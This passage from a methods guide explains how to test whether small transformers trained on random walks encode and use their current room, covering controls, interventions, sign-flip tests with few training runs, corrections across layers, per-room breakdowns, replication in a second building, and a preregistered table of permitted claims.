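2. Compare them with untrained networks, and with a classifier that receives only the last ten moves and colours.
3. Compare them with networks trained on the same walks with the steps in random order. Every network receives ordinary walks when the researcher fits and scores the probe.
4. Change the activations from one room's pattern to another's, and see whether the predicted colour changes to match.
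5. Break the results down by room.
6. Repeat the study with new networks in a second building.

The test of the task should count only predictions for squares the walk enters for the first time. A random walker often returns to squares it has just left. In the middle of a room, one move in four undoes the previous one. On those squares, a network can predict the colour by copying it from earlier in the walk. On new squares, copying doesn't help, and guessing scores about 25%. The researcher sets the pass mark at 90%.

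*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) describes a study that stopped at this stage. The study was designed to test whether the difference between a language model's activations for two operations, such as "next" and "previous", has the same effect in another set of symbols, such as letters instead of numbers. In the design stage, the model gave the exact answer in only 60.6% of 720 trials, and 11 of 36 groups of trials met the standard, so Shan did not go on to the planned intervention stage. If a model often gets a task wrong, a failed intervention might only mean that there was no working process to change.

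In the later study, Shan fixed 36 candidate transfers in advance and measured each one only if the model got at least 14 of 16 items right for every operation and symbol set involved. Candidates that failed this screen still counted in the correction for multiple tests, so the screen did not make the correction more lenient.

For the intervention, the walker is in room A, and the researcher picks moves that would each lead to three different colours from rooms A, B and C. The researcher then adds the average difference between B's and A's activations to the network's activations, which should make it predict the colour the move would lead to from B. As a control, the researcher instead adds the average difference between C's and A's activations, scaled to the same length. Under the preregistered criterion, the intervention passes if the network predicts B's colour at least 20 percentage points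 more often with B's shift than with C's.

A shift in a random direction would be too weak a control. On a scale where 1 is the full effect of changing the operation, Shan's real shift scored 0.55, a shift for the wrong operation scored 0.29, and random shifts of the same length scored about 0.03. So about half the effect was not specific to the operation, and random shifts alone would not have revealed this.

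The intervention also needs a positive control, because later layers might recover the old room from earlier steps in the walk. The researcher copies in the complete activations from a walk at the same spot in room B. If the prediction still doesn't change, the edit is in the wrong place, and its failure is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the room.

### When an early test fails

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, applied controls in sequence to networks pretrained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. To support a claim that pretraining gives an advantage, a network had to meet four conditions:

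1. It beats a classifier that uses hand-designed features.
2. The 95% interval for its lead excludes zero.
3. Its pretraining data did not include the test recordings or a closely related source.
4. It beats the same network with random weights, and its probe does better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

Once a claim fails a condition, later successes cannot restore it. None of the six tasks met all four conditions. On seizure detection in 23 children, a network called REVE scored an AUROC of 0.793 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.691 with random weights and 0.502 with shuffled labels. But its lead over the strongest hand-designed comparison was 5.4 points, with an interval that included zero (−0.4 to 11.2), so Zare did not claim an advantage. On Korean recordings of people with and without dementia, REVE scored 0.570 with its pretrained weights and 0.667 with random ones, while simple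 features scored 0.734.

The seizure result shows both the benefit and the drawback of a strict order. The network outperformed random weights, which supports the narrower claim that pretraining contributed something but does not establish that the network is better than simpler methods. A plan should therefore state which narrower claim would still be supported after each failure. Zare formulated the conditions after the analyses, so the study illustrates the method but does not show a registered sequence working as planned.

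A fixed order also removes the need to correct for the number of tests. The study can make a false claim only if it passes the earliest test at which the claimed effect is absent. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that the sequence produces any false claim is also at most 5%.

### Runs as the independent units

With 1,000 new walks, each network gets about 85,000 scored steps. They all come from one training run, so they are not independent observations of what training does. Suppose two untrained networks score 0.30 and 0.32 only because their random weights differ. An analysis that treated the steps as independent would put the difference at about nine standard errors.

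The runs are the independent units. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) likewise treats checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, as repeated measurements of one run.

Suppose the gains over the untrained networks are 0.14, 0.09, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.09, which average 0.12. As in Leutenegger's study, five pairs have 32 equally likely combinations of signs if training makes no difference. In a sign-flip test, the researcher calculates the average gain for each combination. Only the original signs give 0.12 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that the test requires independent pairs whose differences are symmetric about their mean, but not a normal distribution.

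No result from five pairs can give a smaller p-value. The table gives the smallest possible values for other numbers of pairs.

| Matched pairs | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 12 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

Five pairs are therefore enough only if the researcher has registered the direction of the effect. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, at first stated that five wins and no losses would pass a two-sided test, then corrected the number to six. With five pairs, even one small loss can raise p above 0.05. Gains of 0.22, 0.17, 0.14, 0.09 and −0.02 have the same average of 0.12, but p is 2/32, or 0.063.

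The p-value of 0.031 is evidence that the gain is above zero, which is a weaker claim than a gain above 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from each of the original gains and repeating the test gives a p-value of 7/32, or 0.22. The average gain is above 0.10, but the true gain may be below it (the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.16). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sensibly treats tests with few possible rearrangements as support for an effect size fixed in advance, not as the finding itself.

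Three pairs of training runs are too few, even when all three differences have the same sign. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a pilot in which one way of choosing training prompts beat random choice by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. With only three pairs, the one-sided p-value could not be lower than 0.125, even though each model was tested on 120 prompts.

A small number of runs also gives only a rough idea of how reliably a result will recur. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calculates that after eight runs without a success, the true success rate could be as high as 37%. By the same formula, after five successes in five runs, the true rate could be as low as 48%.

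### Testing several layers

The error rate changes if the researcher tests all four layers and reports the best. If training has no effect and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p = 1/32 is

1 − (31/32)⁴ = 0.12

Layers of the same network usually give similar results, so the real figure is probably between 3% and 12%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Five pairs can never give a p-value that low, so the researcher would need seven.

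A better method uses the similarity between layers. For each of the 32 sign patterns, the researcher reverses the signs of all four layers in a pair together and records the largest of the four average gains. The p-value is the share of patterns in which this maximum is at least as large as the one in the real data. It can still be as low as 1/32, so five pairs are enough to test all four layers. Hemerik notes that such resampling methods can be much more powerful than other corrections because they adapt to dependence between the tests.

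The plan in the table avoids the problem by naming layer 3. If layer 3 fails and layer 2 does well, the layer 2 result is a hypothesis to test with new seeds. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026), a study of small networks with up to twelve matched pairs, also has the rule that secondary outcomes cannot turn a failed registered test into a pass.

### One room or eight

An average gain of 0.12 over eight rooms can mean a gain of 0.12 in every room. It can also come from a single one:

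(0.96 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/8 = 0.12

This could happen if one room had an unusual arrangement, such as a solid block of red, and the controls almost never gave that room as an answer. More runs would not reveal the problem, because all five networks might learn to recognise the red block. The sign-flip test would then give p = 1/32, the same as for a gain spread over eight rooms.

The researcher therefore tabulates the answers given for each true room. A room counts as contributing if its rate of true answers minus its rate of false answers, the measure applied to Kundu's networks, is at least 0.10 higher than the same difference for each control. The intervention results need the same breakdown, because the edits might work only between two or three rooms.

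### A second building

All five networks learned the same building, so their agreement doesn't show whether the result holds for other arrangements of colours. The researcher therefore trains new networks on a second building, which has new colours and a branching layout, and keeps the same layer, measures and pass marks. Results can change a good deal on new data. Five of Shan's 36 candidates passed on the first set of data, but only one of those five passed on the second.

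Shan also repeated the successful test with different software and got identical estimates. That is good evidence against a programming error, but it adds no independent evidence about the model. Shan's very small p-value of 13/65,536 comes from 16 symbols in one language model, so it supports a consistent effect across those symbols but is not evidence about any other model.

The second building can also include a harder case, in which two rooms share a patch of nine squares. Dedieu and colleagues' room similarly contained the same 4 × 4 patch in two places. Inside the shared patch, the latest colours are the same in both rooms, so the network can tell the rooms apart only by using what came before. Failing to tell them apart at the middle square should not count against the claim, because every move from there leads to the same colour in both rooms and the network has no immediate need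 to distinguish them.

### What each outcome permits

Shan's paper includes a table of permitted and prohibited claims, which rules out any claim about other models, for example. The researcher can write such a table before the study, when there is no result to defend.

| Outcome | Strongest sentence permitted |
|---|---|
| The networks do not learn the task | The study did not test the claim. |
| The gain over untrained networks misses the mark, but its interval includes 0.10 | The study did not find the predicted gain and cannot rule it out. |
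| The interval for that gain lies wholly below 0.10 | In this building, training does not make the room easier to read from layer 3 by as much as 0.10. |
| The networks beat untrained ones but not shuffled-data ones | Training makes the room easier to read, but the study did not show that the order of the steps matters. |
| The networks beat both, but the intervention fails | Training on ordered walks leads these networks to encode the room. The study did not show that they use it. |
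| The intervention works, but fewer than six rooms contribute | These networks encode and use the difference between the rooms listed. |
| At least six rooms contribute, but the second building fails | These networks encode and use the room in the first building, and the result did not repeat in the second. |
| Every test succeeds | Transformers of this design encode and use the room in two buildings. |

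The researcher breaks the results down by room wherever the sequence stops, since this needs no new runs. Any claim about encoding has to state how many rooms contributed to the result. No outcome would justify the claim that "the network has a map of the building", because that would require evidence about distances or routes.

### Costs, and what to keep

The full design needs ten training runs for each of the two buildings, five on ordinary walks and five on shuffled ones. About five pilot runs bring the total to about 25. If each run takes half an hour, as it did for the larger networks in *Natural Ungrokking*, the training takes about 12.5 hours on one graphics processor. Writing and checking the scoring program will probably take longer.

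Even the smallest study should keep the controls that require no training, which are the untrained networks, the classifier for recent steps, the intervention and the table by room. If only ten runs are possible, the researcher should drop the second building first. The researcher can make up for part of the loss by giving each of the five seeds its own building, which adds no work because a program draws the colours. The five results then cover five buildings, but the researcher can no longer check whether the same room fails in every run.

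If only five runs are possible, all five should use ordinary walks, because training some on shuffled data would leave too few pairs to reach p = 0.05. The study then can't separate the effect of ordered walks from the effect of training in general, so the strongest claim it can support is that training makes the room easier to read.

If the researcher can do only one training run, they can still compare the trained network with 20 untrained ones, using the test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The conclusion would then apply only to that network.
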